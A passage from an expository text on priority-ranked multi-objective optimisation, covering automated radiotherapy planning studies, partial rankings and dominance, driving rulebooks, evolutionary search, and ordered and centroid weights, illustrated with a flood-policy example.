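In practice, some targets are well out of reach. The first goal on the prostate list has a target of 30 Gy for the average dose to the rectum, weighted towards the parts that receive the most. In the plan van Haveren reports for one patient, this dose was 62.2 Gy. The next two goals, also for the rectum, were missed by a wide margin. For these goals the program pushed the dose as low as possible, in strict order, and only the 3% allowance left room for the rest of the list. Lower down, the bladder dose met its 40 Gy target,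 ending at 33.0 Gy. So one wish-list can act as a strict order near the top and as a set of targets further down, depending on the patient's anatomy.

Going through the list goal by goal is slow because each goal needs its own optimisation. Van Haveren and colleagues, including Ogryczak, replaced the sequence with a single optimisation. Their method uses a series of increasingly strict sets of targets and finds the plan whose worst-placed objective gets furthest along the series. It also includes a weighted sum, which makes the result Pareto-optimal and influences the trade-offs. For 30 prostate patients, the average computing time fell from 12.4 to 1.2 minutes. All the plans were clinically acceptable, with slightly better results for the higher priorities and slightly worse ones for the lower. For 15 patients with head and neck cancer and 22 objectives, the time fell from 209.2 to 9.5 minutes.

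The group had tuned the weights in that sum by trial and error on five of the prostate patients. When it instead used the small uniform weights common in the literature, the plans for some patients were no longer acceptable. The highest dose at 15 millimetres from the tumour, for instance, was on average 7.5 Gy above that of the two-phase method, compared with 0.2 Gy for the tuned weights. Both runs used the same ranking and targets, so these alone were not enough to determine a good plan.

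### Automated plans against manual ones

Several hospitals have compared plans from ranked lists with manual plans for the same patients. *Fully automated, multi-criterial planning for Volumetric Modulated Arc Therapy* (Heijmen, Voet and colleagues, 2018) reports a large comparison at four centres. Each centre supplied 30 manual prostate plans, 10 to configure the program and 20 for the comparison. The researchers judged the advantages of the automated plans clinically relevant. The size of the difference varied greatly between patients, which the researchers took as a sign that manual planning is inconsistent.

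Trivellato, Caricato and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive dosimetric and clinical evaluation of lexicographic optimization-based planning for cervical cancer*, tested mCycle, a commercial relative of the Rotterdam program. They tuned the list on four patients and compared plans for 20 others. Two senior oncologists each chose blind between the two plans for every patient and picked the automated one in more than 75% of cases. The median time per plan fell from four hours to just over one. The measured differences were much smaller than the oncologists' preferences suggest. Doses to the organs were comparable, and neither the better coverage of the target (a median of 99.2% against 98.0%) nor the higher overall quality score (0.73 against 0.69) was statistically significant. Six of the 20 automated plans needed small manual adjustments.

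The program's second pass improves each goal it has already met as far as possible, or up to a "sufficient value" if the user has set one. A sufficient value is a second target, so it brings back the risk of stopping too early. Only one goal on the cervical list, for the bowel, has a sufficient value.

In *Proof of concept of fully automated adaptive workflow for head and neck radiotherapy*, Muti, Felisi and colleagues (2025) used the same program for 20 patients and cut the planning time from two hours to ten minutes. A physician who did not know the source of the plans preferred the automated one for 13 of the 20 patients (65%). Choosing at random would give a result at least this good about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the automated plans were better. The median highest dose to the brainstem was higher in the automated plans, at 26.7 Gy against 22.3 Gy, though both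 are far below the limit of 54 Gy. Both mCycle studies had a co-author from Elekta, the company that makes the program.

The comparison by Huiskes, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of fully automated intensity-modulated proton therapy with and without transmission beams*, bears most directly on the final pass. They used Erasmus-iCycle to plan proton treatment for cancer of the upper throat, tuned the list on three patients and tested it on 21. These are some of the median results:

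| Measure | Manual plans | Automated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose, core of the brainstem | 33.3 Gy | 23.5 Gy |
| Highest dose, crossing of the optic nerves | 7.6 Gy | 0.5 Gy |
| Mean dose, salivary gland on the far side | 17.4 Gy | 15.8 Gy |
| Mean dose, middle throat muscle | 32.1 Gy | 33.2 Gy |
| Predicted risk of moderate or worse dry mouth | 35.5% | 34.2% |
| Predicted risk of moderate or worse swallowing problems | 7.2% | 7.2% |

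Coverage of the main tumour area under simulated errors was sufficient for 16 patients with the automated plans and 15 with the manual ones. Huiskes and colleagues attribute the automated plans' lower organ doses to the program, which keeps lowering doses wherever it can, while planners stop once a plan meets the clinical limits. The planners thus behave like a goal program, and their plans miss possible improvements.

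Most of the large reductions were at doses already well below the limits. Huiskes and colleagues expect them to matter mainly for patients who need radiation again later, and the predicted risks of side effects barely change. The two sets of plans also came from different dose-calculation programs, which could explain part of the difference. More generally, these comparisons used patients who had already been treated, and they measured doses and doctors' opinions rather than recovery. They also compared a whole automated system with a person who was short of time, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from ranked targets.

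### Moving one goal up the list

Cristoforetti, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Trading robustness*, kept the two-phase planning method from Rotterdam but changed the ranking. Patients never lie in exactly the same position twice, and proton beams may stop slightly too early or too late, so a plan that looks good on screen can miss part of the tumour. Planners usually handle this separately, for example by treating a margin around the tumour. Cristoforetti and colleagues instead made robustness one of the ranked goals, measured by how much the dose in the tumour varies across 100 simulated errors. They used scans from a lung cancer dataset.

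A simulated error counted as passed if at least 95% of the tumour still received at least 95% of the prescribed dose. The group required 90% of simulated errors to pass, a threshold it admits is arbitrary. Ranking robustness below all the dose goals raised the pass rate from 80% to 89% and hardly changed the dose distribution. With robustness ranked first, every simulated error passed, but the organs received higher doses and the high-dose region fitted the tumour less closely. Combining robustness with the dose goals at every rank, instead of ranking it separately, gave a pass rate of 92% and a slightly lower lung dose than a conventional plan with a margin, which had a pass rate of 80%.

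## Priority groups and incomplete rankings

A council may agree that safety comes first but disagree about whether savings or habitat comes second. It can leave this open by putting both in one priority group, a set of unordered objectives that share a rank. Strict priority applies between groups. Within a group, one policy beats another only by dominating it on that group's objectives.

With safety above {savings, habitat}, P1 and P2 remain because they tie for the best safety score and neither dominates the other. With {safety, savings} above habitat, P1, P3, P4, P6 and P7 remain because no other policy dominates them on safety and savings. P5 and P8 have the two best habitat scores but are eliminated because P4 is safer and saves more. Habitat would count only between policies tied on both safety and savings, and no policies in the table are tied on both.

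A ranking can also have gaps that don't form groups. Suppose the council agrees only that safety outranks savings, and has no view on where habitat belongs. One rule covers this case as well as the groups. Policy $x$ beats policy $y$ if their scores differ and $x$ makes up for every loss with a gain on a more important objective:

$$v_k(x) < v_k(y) \ \text{ requires } \ v_j(x) > v_j(y) \ \text{ for some } j \text{ ranked above } k$$

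Without any ranking, a gain on one objective cannot make up for a loss on another, so the rule reduces to ordinary dominance. With a complete ranking, the rule gives strict priority to higher-ranked objectives. With a partial ranking, it is a weaker form of dominance in which a gain on a higher-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a lower-ranked one. For example, if safety outranks savings and habitat is unranked, P2 beats P4 because it is better for habitat and its extra safety makes up for scoring 55 points lower on savings. Under this ranking, P1, P2, P5 and P8 remain.

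### Junker's two readings

Junker calls the policies that remain after weakened dominance is applied G-preferred. He contrasts them with B-preferred policies, which are best under at least one strict order that agrees with the partial ranking. The letters refer to earlier work on default reasoning by Geffner and Grosof (G) and by Brewka (B).

| What the council has ranked | Strict orders that fit | B-preferred | G-preferred |
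|---|---|---|---|
| Safety above {savings, habitat} | 2 | P1, P2 | P1, P2 |
| {Safety, savings} above habitat | 2 | P1, P7 | P1, P3, P4, P6, P7 |
| Safety above savings, habitat unranked | 3 | P1, P2, P8 | P1, P2, P5, P8 |
| Nothing | 6 | P1, P2, P7, P8 | All eight efficient policies |

Every B-preferred policy is also G-preferred. Suppose $x$ wins under a strict order that fits the ranking, but $y$ beats $x$ under weakened dominance. Consider the first objective in that order on which their scores differ. The two policies tie on every objective ranked above it, so $y$ has no higher-ranked gain to offset a loss there and must be better on it. But then $y$ would also beat $x$ in the strict order, which contradicts the assumption.

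The converse fails for P3, P4 and P6. They are not best on any objective, so they never win under a strict order. But with {safety, savings} on top, weakened dominance keeps them because no other policy matches any of them on both objectives.

All G-preferred policies are efficient, because if $y$ dominates $x$, then $y$ is no worse than $x$ on any objective and beats $x$ under any ranking. All B-preferred policies are also G-preferred, so they are efficient too.

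The G-preferred and B-preferred sets coincide when the ranking is complete, because only one order fits it. Junker proves that they also coincide for ranked groups if no objective takes more than two values. A yes-or-no objective has no middle score, so there are no compromises to lose. With safety above {savings, habitat}, the sets coincide only because of which policies are on the list. If the earlier policy with scores of 95, 18 and 45 were added, the sets would differ, because that policy is G-preferred but wins under no strict order and so is not B-preferred.

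Junker finds the compromises by applying the result for yes-or-no objectives. He replaces each objective with a series of yes-or-no criteria, such as "safety is at least 90", that keep the objective's rank. A strict order that begins with "safety is at least 90" and "savings are at least 70" selects P4, as the same targets did. For ranked groups, the B-preferred policies of the new problem are exactly the G-preferred policies of the original.

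### Why the council left a gap

The set the council needs depends on why its ranking is incomplete. If the councillors believe that either safety or savings should have strict priority, but haven't settled which, they need only P1 and P7, because P4 loses under either order. If they left the two unranked because they want to trade one against the other, P4 may be the best policy, and the B-preferred list would omit it.

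Rankings in work on self-driving cars include gaps of both kinds. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rulebook as a partially ranked set of rules, each of which measures how badly a trajectory violates some requirement. They use weakened dominance to compare trajectories. In one example, a car meets an obstacle. Getting past it ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. Staying in lane and keeping a safe distance rank between them, but not relative to each other. Two trajectories survive, one that stays in lane but passes close to the obstacle and one that crosses the lane boundary to keep its distance. Ranking either of the two middle rules above the other leaves only one trajectory.

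Censi and colleagues expect regulators to set some priorities and developers to add others until the order is complete. They prove that if one trajectory ranks above another, it still does after a priority is added, so the list of survivors can shrink but not grow. In the flood table, ranking safety above savings cuts the list from P1, P3, P4, P6 and P7 to P1, and the opposite ranking cuts it to P7.

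The council therefore can't reach P4 by adding priorities, but it can by merging the two objectives into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues also allow this for rules of equal rank, provided that all the weights are positive. With weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for savings, P4 has the highest total, 66, followed by P6 with 65.5. Habitat still counts only as a tie-breaker. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) also describes adding a priority and merging objectives, for games in which every player has a partial ranking.

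Junker also proposes choosing the most balanced policy within a group. For {safety, savings}, this means maximising the lower of the two scores, and P6 wins because its lower score, 80, is the highest. The two scores must share a common scale, so the choice depends on how the engineers scored the objectives. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a similar comparison, based on the worst violation among equally ranked rules. It also mentions earlier driving research that listed every complete order compatible with a partial ranking, which is the B-preferred approach.

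The G-preferred list has a practical advantage if the council later sets a minimum standard. Suppose {safety, savings} is on top and the council rules out safety scores below 80. P7 drops out of both lists, and P6 becomes B-preferred. P6 was already on the G-preferred list, but a council that had kept only the B-preferred policies, P1 and P7, would have to go back to the full table to find it. Junker proves that a minimum on a top-ranked objective never adds a G-preferred policy. A minimum on a lower objective can add one. For example, requiring a habitat score of 60 would leave the council with P2, P5 and P8, none of which was on the G-preferred list.

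### Chains, levels and a different filter

Mixed Pareto-lexicographic optimisation combines dominance with strict priority. *Solving Mixed Pareto-Lexicographic Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (Lai, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two structures. In priority chains, each chain ranks its objectives in strict order, but the chains are not ranked against each other. For example, one chain might place safety above savings while another contains only habitat. In priority levels, whole groups of objectives are ranked in strict order.

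For chains, the remaining policies are the G-preferred ones. For levels, Lai and colleagues use a filter that can keep fewer policies. It first keeps the policies that are efficient on the first group's objectives, then, among those, the ones that are efficient on the second group's objectives, and so on. With {safety, savings} ranked above habitat, the first step keeps P1, P3, P4, P6 and P7. The second keeps only P4, which has the best habitat score of the five.

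This filter treats two policies as tied whenever neither dominates the other. P1 and P7 would be tied on safety and savings, although they differ by 25 points on one and 70 on the other. P4 and P6 would also be tied, because P6 saves 15 points more but is 10 points less safe. A 5-point difference in habitat, the lowest-ranked objective, then eliminates P6. The filter suits a council that has no preference among the efficient combinations of safety and savings, but not one that cares a great deal and hasn't decided.

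If the council applied this idea to pairs of policies, the comparisons could form a cycle. P2 beats P4 and P4 beats P1 on habitat, but P1 beats P2 because it is equally safe and saves more. Lai and colleagues give a similar example and therefore filter the whole list at once. The result then depends on which other policies are on the list, as it does with tolerances. If a landowner blocked P1, P2 would pass the first step and win on habitat, so the choice would move from P4 to P2 even though P1 was not the original choice. Adding a priority can also bring back a discarded policy. If the council ranked safety above savings, the choice would move from P4 to P1.

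Weakened dominance avoids these problems. Blocking P1 would add P2 to the list without removing P4. Censi and colleagues also prove that weakened dominance is transitive, which rules out cycles. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, but $x$ is worse than $z$ on some objective $i$. Among $i$ and the objectives ranked above it, pick a highest-ranked one on which the three policies don't all tie. They tie on everything above it, so nothing there could excuse a loss. On the chosen objective, $x$ must therefore be at least as good as $y$, and $y$ at least as good as $z$. Since the three don't all tie, $x$ is better than $z$ there. The chosen objective therefore can't be $i$, so it ranks above $i$ and excuses the loss.

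### Searching large problems

Lai and colleagues built their filter into an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters them to make new ones, and retains the best. A standard algorithm of this kind, NSGA-II, sorts the population into fronts. The undominated solutions form the first front, those undominated once the first is removed form the second, and so on. Their version, PL-NSGA-II, splits each front again by the objectives of the next priority level. It labels the resulting subfronts with infinitesimal numbers to keep the levels in strict order.

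The group tested it on four problems, with 50 runs per algorithm. Two were artificial. The third was a car design problem with mass and acceleration on the top level, and crash intrusion and acceleration on the second. The fourth problem had ten objectives and involved designing a family of three light aircraft. Its top objective was to keep the three aircraft similar. The group measured similarity in bands of 0.05 because smaller differences did not matter. The table shows the average distance from the optimum on the top level, where lower is better.

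| Problem | Objectives on each level | PL-NSGA-II | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-A (artificial) | 3, 2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| PL-B (artificial) | 3, 3, 3 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Car design | 2, 2 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| Aircraft design | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.06 |

The rival methods included NSGA-II with the ranking applied only after the search. It was the best of them on the car problem but still did far worse. A search that ignores the ranking spreads its population over the whole frontier, so few of its solutions land in the part preferred under the ranking.

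The aircraft result is less clear. PL-NSGA-II was the only algorithm that met the similarity requirement in every run, but a rank-based test found no significant difference between it and two rivals that also used priorities. Lai and colleagues point out that this test ignores infinitesimal differences, and PL-NSGA-II did better than the closer rival in a separate test. PL-NSGA-II took about ten minutes per run, while NSGA-II with later filtering took six seconds. On all four problems, Lai and colleagues measured results against the set that their own filter defines as optimal. The tests are therefore good evidence that the algorithm finds this set, but they don't show that a decision maker would want it.

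Weakened dominance can also be hard to compute, because the number of survivors can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) reports route searches on a road map with about 321,000 locations, with one objective ranked above three unranked ones. An earlier exact method finished none of the searches within five minutes. The paper's algorithm finished all but the three largest, and accepting approximate answers made it up to a hundred times faster.

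Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues define an approximate answer loosely. Suppose the tolerance is 10% and a route has costs of 1 and 1, with the more important cost first. A route with costs of 1.05 and 1,000,000 then counts as an acceptable substitute, because its first cost is within the tolerance and the second can be any amount worse. They considered a stricter definition that requires a clear gain on the more important objective. But the proof that their algorithm works requires a substitute for one route to also be a substitute for every route that the original beats, and the stricter definition doesn't guarantee this. Their experiments compare running times and numbers of routes, so they don't show how often very poor substitutes occur.

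### Learning scores and learning priorities

*Hierarchize Pareto Dominance in Multi-Objective Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cheng, Xue and colleagues, 2024) extends lexicographic bandits to chains and levels. Its learner first tries options until it can estimate every score to within a set margin. For levels, it then applies the filter of Lai and colleagues to optimistic estimates of the scores and picks at random from the options that pass. The guaranteed limit on total loss grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so running eight times as many rounds roughly halves the limit on average loss per round.

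For chains, the learner finds the best options on each chain separately and picks at random among all of them. If one chain ranks safety above savings and the other contains only habitat, the learner would eventually pick at random between P1 and P8. It would never settle on P2 or P5, although both survive the filter. Missing them doesn't add to the loss, because Cheng and colleagues measure how far each chosen option is from being efficient under the ranking, and P1 and P8 are already efficient. Low loss therefore doesn't show that the learner has found compromises such as P2 and P5.

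In simulations of 3,000 rounds, a learner that ignored the priorities in the chains accumulated losses at an almost constant rate. One that considered only the top-ranked objectives did well on those but accumulated losses on the lower-ranked ones. The new algorithms' losses levelled off at every rank.

In all of these examples, someone has to state the groups, but Song, Gebhardt and colleagues (2025) infer them from behaviour in *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation*. Their program arranges virtual windows around a person wearing a mixed-reality headset. It has five objectives: low neck strain, low shoulder load, a comfortable distance, placement within the field of view, and placement near related physical objects, such as a music player beside a phone. When the user moves a window, the program calculates how much each objective changed, giving recent moves more weight. From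 these changes, it sorts the objectives into high, middle and low priority. It then runs PL-NSGA-II and chooses the layout whose scores are closest to those of the user's own placements.

Twelve people compared this program with fully manual arrangement and with a version that had no priority groups. They moved significantly fewer windows with the priority groups than with either alternative, and preferred the resulting layouts to those of the version without groups. They had no significant preference between these layouts and their own manual ones, and workload and overall user experience did not differ significantly either. Song and colleagues expect the differences in user experience to become significant in a larger sample, but since only twelve people took part, those differences could just as well disappear.

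Moving one window is weak evidence that a user puts neck strain strictly ahead of reach, since they may only want a little less strain. The program stays close to the user's own placements and revises the priority groups after each round, so a wrong guess means only a few more moves. It is harder for a town to correct its priorities after it has built the wrong flood wall.

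## Rankings read as an order of weights

A council that ranks safety above savings, and savings above habitat, may mean only that a point of safety is worth at least as much as a point of savings, and a point of savings at least as much as a point of habitat. It hasn't said how much more they are worth. On this reading, a large gain on a lower objective can make up for a small loss on a higher one, which strict priority never allows. In terms of the weighted sum, the council accepts any weights that satisfy

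$$w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

These are the ordered weights. They include equal weights, and they include weights so steep that they imitate strict priority.

Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, give several reasons to ask for a ranking of weights instead of exact values. People find it easier to express value judgements in words than in numbers, they may not want to reveal exact weights in public, and a committee may be unable to agree on them. The psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues also argued that asking for precise numbers produces less reliable answers, and that a choice based on rough weights is usually not much worse.

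### The partial-sum test

There are infinitely many ordered weights, but the engineers don't need to try them all. For each policy, let $T_1$ be the safety score, $T_2$ the sum of safety and savings, and $T_3$ the sum of all three scores. The weighted sum can then be rewritten as

$$V = (w_1 - w_2)\,T_1 + (w_2 - w_3)\,T_2 + w_3\,T_3$$

With ordered weights, none of the three coefficients is negative. So if each of one policy's running totals is at least as high as the corresponding total for another policy, its weighted sum is also at least as high.

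The converse also holds, because three of the ordered weightings each depend on a single running total. Putting all the weight on safety gives $T_1$, splitting it equally between safety and savings gives $T_2/2$, and splitting it equally among all three objectives gives $T_3/3$. A policy that is behind on any running total is therefore behind overall under one of these weightings. So one policy beats another under all ordered weights exactly when none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. Sarabando and Dias call this cumulative dominance.

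| Policy | Safety | Safety + savings | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 95 | 115 | 145 |
| P2 | 95 | 110 | 170 |
| P3 | 94 | 154 | 194 |
| P4 | 90 | 160 | 215 |
| P5 | 85 | 125 | 205 |
| P6 | 80 | 165 | 215 |
| P7 | 70 | 160 | 195 |
| P8 | 60 | 125 | 220 |
| P9 | 88 | 153 | 198 |

P4 beats P5, P7 and P9, which leaves six efficient policies: P1, P2, P3, P4, P6 and P8. P4 scores 5 points higher than P5 on safety and 30 points higher on savings, which outweighs P5's 25-point lead on habitat whenever the weights follow the ranking. P4 and P7 tie if safety and savings share all the weight equally, but P4 wins under all other weights that follow the ranking.

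The strict-priority winner always passes this test, because its running total is higher than any rival's at the first objective on which the two differ. A policy with the highest unweighted total also passes if no other policy ties with it, which is why the list includes P8 even though the council ranked safety first.

With many objectives, the partial-sum test removes far more than ordinary dominance does. Take two random policies whose scores are independent and on the same scale. The gap between their running totals behaves like a random walk that takes one step per objective, and one policy beats the other if the gap never changes sign. By a theorem that the Danish mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen proved in the 1950s, the probability of this is

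$$2 \times \binom{2m}{m} \Big/ 4^m$$

which is 62.5% for three objectives, 35% for ten and 25% for twenty. With twenty objectives, the probability of ordinary dominance is only about one in 500,000. Because the flood objectives conflict, only four of the 36 pairs in the table pass the partial-sum test, where independence would predict 22 or 23.

The same approach works for incomplete rankings. If the council puts safety first but leaves savings and habitat unranked, the engineers compare the policies under four weightings instead of three, adding one that splits the weight equally between safety and habitat. P5 is now kept because it has the highest score under that weighting, 82.5, but P7 is still removed. *Ranking with Partial Information* (Kirkwood and Sarin, 1985) derives conditions under which partial information about weights is enough to rank a pair of options. It also gives an algorithm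 that combines these pairwise results into a partial ranking of all the options, and uses it to evaluate materials for nuclear waste containment.

### Policies that no rival beats but that never win

A policy can pass the partial-sum test without being the best under any ordered weights. Suppose there are two objectives and three policies that score (10, 0), (4, 10) and (0, 20). Their running totals are 10 and 10, 4 and 14, and 0 and 20, so none of the three beats another under all ordered weights. If $w$ is the weight on the first objective, their weighted sums are

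$$10w, \qquad 10 - 6w, \qquad 20 - 20w$$

The middle policy scores higher than (10, 0) only if $w$ is below 0.625, and higher than (0, 20) only if $w$ is above about 0.714. No value of $w$ meets both conditions, so one of the other two policies always scores highest, and which one depends on $w$.

*Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Hazen, 1986) calls a policy potentially optimal if some acceptable weights make it the best, and relates this property to dominance. In the example, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 20) is (5, 10), which dominates (4, 10). The town can't build half of each policy, but the average's weighted sum always lies between those of the two policies, so at least one of them scores higher than (4, 10). In general, a policy scores below the best one under every ordered weighting exactly when some mixture of its rivals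 has higher running totals at every step.

The policy (4, 10) is *unsupported*, which means that it is efficient but no weights make it the best. P5 and P7 are supported, but they dropped out because the only weights that make them the best contradict the council's ranking. P5, for example, comes first with a weight of 0.6 on safety, 0.4 on habitat and nothing on savings. In the flood table, the two filters keep the same policies, because each of the six that pass the partial-sum test also wins under some ordered weights.

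A filter that keeps only possible winners is safe if the council's values are a weighted sum and the council will learn the weights before it chooses. If it has to choose without knowing them, the filter can remove the most cautious option. For example, if (6, 7) replaces (4, 10), it also never wins, but it is at most 4 points behind the best policy under any ordered weights, while (10, 0) can be 5 points behind and (0, 20) can be 10 behind. The partial-sum test keeps all three. This test is also the better filter if the council's first choice might become unavailable, because a policy that never comes first can still come second.

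The mining firm's mixed site, which yields (4, 4), fails even the partial-sum test if the first mineral ranks higher. Its running totals are 4 and 8, against 10 and 10 for the site that yields (10, 0). A tolerance of 6 selected the mixed site under the same ranking, so how mild a reading is doesn't determine whether it keeps a particular compromise.

### The same ranking on a different scale

Strict priority gives the same result however the engineers scale the scores. The partial-sum test does not, because it adds points from different scales. If the engineers scored savings from 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 100, every savings score would triple. P7 would come back, because its total for safety and savings would rise to 340, the highest in the table. P8 would drop out, because its running totals of 60, 255 and 350 would all be below P4's 90, 300 and 355. The policies and the ranking would be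 unchanged, but the ranking would allow a different set of exchange rates. A point of savings could still weigh as much as a point of safety, but it would equal only a third of a point on the old scale.

In *Two techniques to reduce the Pareto optimal solutions in multi-objective optimization problems*, Ahmadi and Foroutannia (2024) prove that applying the same increasing linear function to every objective does not change the results of filters of this kind. The proof covers converting every score in the table from a 0-to-100 scale to a 0-to-10 scale, but not rescaling savings alone.

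A ranking of weights therefore has no clear meaning until the council knows what a point on each scale stands for. Sarabando and Dias cite the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's warning, in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), that confusing weights with importance is a critical mistake.

As with exact weights, the remedy is to compare swings from worst to best, but the council only has to rank them. It imagines a policy with the worst scores in the table, 60 for safety, 15 for savings and 30 for habitat, and chooses which score it would most like to raise to its best level, then which it would raise next. The engineers rescale each objective so that its worst score becomes 0 and its best becomes 100, and the council's choices give the order of the weights on the new scales.

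This order can differ from the one the council started with. Suppose its weights per original point are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for habitat. The swing in safety is 35 points, so it is worth 0.5 × 35 = 17.5. The swing in savings is worth 0.3 × 75 = 22.5, and the swing in habitat 0.2 × 65 = 13. Savings come first because the policies differ much more in savings than in safety. With this order, the partial-sum test leaves P4, P6 and P7. If the council instead applied its original ranking to the rescaled scores, it would keep P1 to P4 and lose P6, its second-best policy.

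Swings also depend on the list of policies. Adding a policy with a safety score of 20 would widen the safety range to 75 points and make that swing worth 37.5. Safety would then move to the top, although the council's values had not changed. The council can avoid this by fixing the worst and best levels for each objective before it ranks the swings, and keeping those levels if the list changes.

### Pruning with random weights

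Engineers often use simulation to apply this reading of a ranking. *Practical solutions for multi-objective optimization* (Taboada, Baheranwala and colleagues, 2007) uses this method to shorten a list of designs for reliable systems. The test case is the redundancy allocation problem, in which a designer decides which components to use in each part of a system and how many spares to add. More spares make the system more reliable, but also heavier and more expensive.

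*Multi-objective optimization algorithms considering objective preferences and solution clusters* (Taboada, 2007) presents a method as a compromise between returning a single solution and returning the whole frontier. A genetic algorithm first finds the efficient designs. The designer then ranks the objectives without giving any numbers, and a program puts the scores on a common scale. The program draws a random set of weights that respects the ranking, calculates the weighted sum for every efficient design and records the design with the best sum. It repeats this many times and keeps every design that came out best at least once. The thesis also describes MoPriGA, a genetic algorithm that uses the ranking during the search to concentrate on the part of the frontier the designer cares about.

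*Solution of stochastic multi-objective system design problems* (2004) applied an early version of this kind of filter to more than 1,000 efficient designs. The designers wanted a reliable system, but also little uncertainty in the estimate of its reliability. *Multi-objective scheduling problems* (2008) applied the random-weight method to the bottleneck of a production line for printed wiring boards. The early applications had three or four objectives. *Post-Pareto Optimality Methods For The Analysis Of Large Pareto Sets* (Carrillo, 2013) extended the method to any number.

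Sarabando and Dias describe a simple way to draw ordered weights so that all of them are equally likely. For three objectives, two random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces, and the lengths of the pieces, sorted from longest to shortest, are the weights. Cuts at 0.25 and 0.90 give pieces of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, so the weights are 0.65 for safety, 0.25 for savings and 0.10 for habitat. P4 scores highest with these weights, at 81.5, compared with 80.1 for P3.

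With only three objectives, areas in a triangle of weights give the exact share of draws that each policy would win. The table gives these shares for the ranking safety, savings, habitat, with the original scores and then with each objective rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Original scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| P2 | 0.4% | 2% |
| P3 | 20% | 51% |
| P4 | 59% | 47% |
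| P6 | 20% | 0 |
| P8 | 0.4% | 0 |

On the original scores, the full method reduces eight efficient policies to six, but a short simulation will probably miss some of them. P1, the strict-priority winner, comes first in only about one draw in 1,750. In a run of 100 draws, P1 has about a 6% chance of making the shortlist, and P2 and P8 each have about a 35% chance. The engineers would need about 5,300 draws for a 95% chance of finding P1. For a short list of policies, they can avoid sampling by solving a small linear program for each policy to check whether any ordered weights make it the best.

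Missing P1 does little harm if the council regards all ordered weights as equally plausible. But a council that cares overwhelmingly about safety also ranks safety first, and P1 or P2 is the right choice for that council. The table's frequencies are therefore the probabilities that each policy is best for this council only if the random draws describe what the engineers believe about its weights.

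The way the weights are drawn also affects which policies are favoured. A programmer might pick three random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them and divide each by their sum. The weights are then in the right order, but the largest averages about 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the method with the cut interval, so the draws favour policies with more even scores. *Comparison of Two Random Weight Generators for Multi-Objective Optimization*, by Carrillo and Almanza, compares two ways of generating weights for this kind of pruning, and Carrillo's thesis includes a method with a deliberately non-uniform generator.

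The method keeps only winners, so no number of draws can recover an unsupported policy. Sooktip and Wattanapongsakorn (2014), in *Pruning algorithm for multi-objective optimization with decision maker's preferences*, propose another filter based on a ranking of objectives. They report that it is generally effective on a redundancy problem and easy for non-experts to use. Ease of use is an advantage of asking only for a ranking, but it also makes the mistake Keeney warned about more likely.

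### Centroid weights

Instead of drawing many weights, the council can use their average. For three objectives, the ordered weights form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same three weightings that proved the partial-sum test. The centre of the triangle is the average of its corners:

$$\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\ \tfrac{5}{18},\ \tfrac{2}{18}\right) \approx (0.61,\ 0.28,\ 0.11)$$

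These are the rank-order centroid weights. With $m$ objectives, the weight for rank $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

A policy's centroid score is the average of its three running averages, so a policy that beats another in the partial-sum test always gets a higher centroid score. On the original flood scores, P4 has the highest centroid score at 80.6, followed by P3 at 78.6 and P6 at 78.1.

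The formula assigns very unequal weights when there are many objectives. With ten, the top objective gets 0.293 and the bottom one 0.01, a ratio of about 29 to 1 that the ranking itself does not require.

*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compares three published formulas for turning a ranking into weights. All three were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and centroid weights were the most accurate. The paper also notes that the method extends to incomplete rankings. For example, if safety ranks first but savings and habitat are not ranked against each other, averaging the centroids of the two possible orders gives weights of about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19, and P4 still scores highest.

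Sarabando and Dias compared centroid weights with three other rules on random problems with 5, 10 or 15 criteria and between 5 and 50 options. For each combination, they generated 5,000 problems with random scores, rescaled so that the best option on each criterion scored 1 and the worst scored 0. They also drew a set of "true" weights at random from the ordered weights. They then applied each rule using the scores and the order of the weights, but not the weights themselves. The hit rate is the share of problems in which a rule's top option was also the best under the true weights.

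| Rule | Chooses the policy with | Average hit rate | Choice in the flood table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid weights | Highest weighted sum at the centroid | 81% | P4 |
| Maximin | Highest worst-case weighted sum | 67% | P4 and P6 tie |
| Minimax regret | Smallest worst-case gap to a better policy | 64% | P4 |
| Central value | Highest midpoint between worst and best case | 63% | P4 |

With centroid weights, the hit rate fell moderately as the number of options grew and rose slightly with the number of criteria. The other rules did worse as either number grew. The two options with the highest centroid scores included the best one in about 90% of cases, and the top three included it in about 95%. So a ranking of weights provided most of the information needed for a shortlist. When the scores on each criterion were also known only as rankings, the hit rate for centroid weights fell from 76–88%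 to 70–78%.

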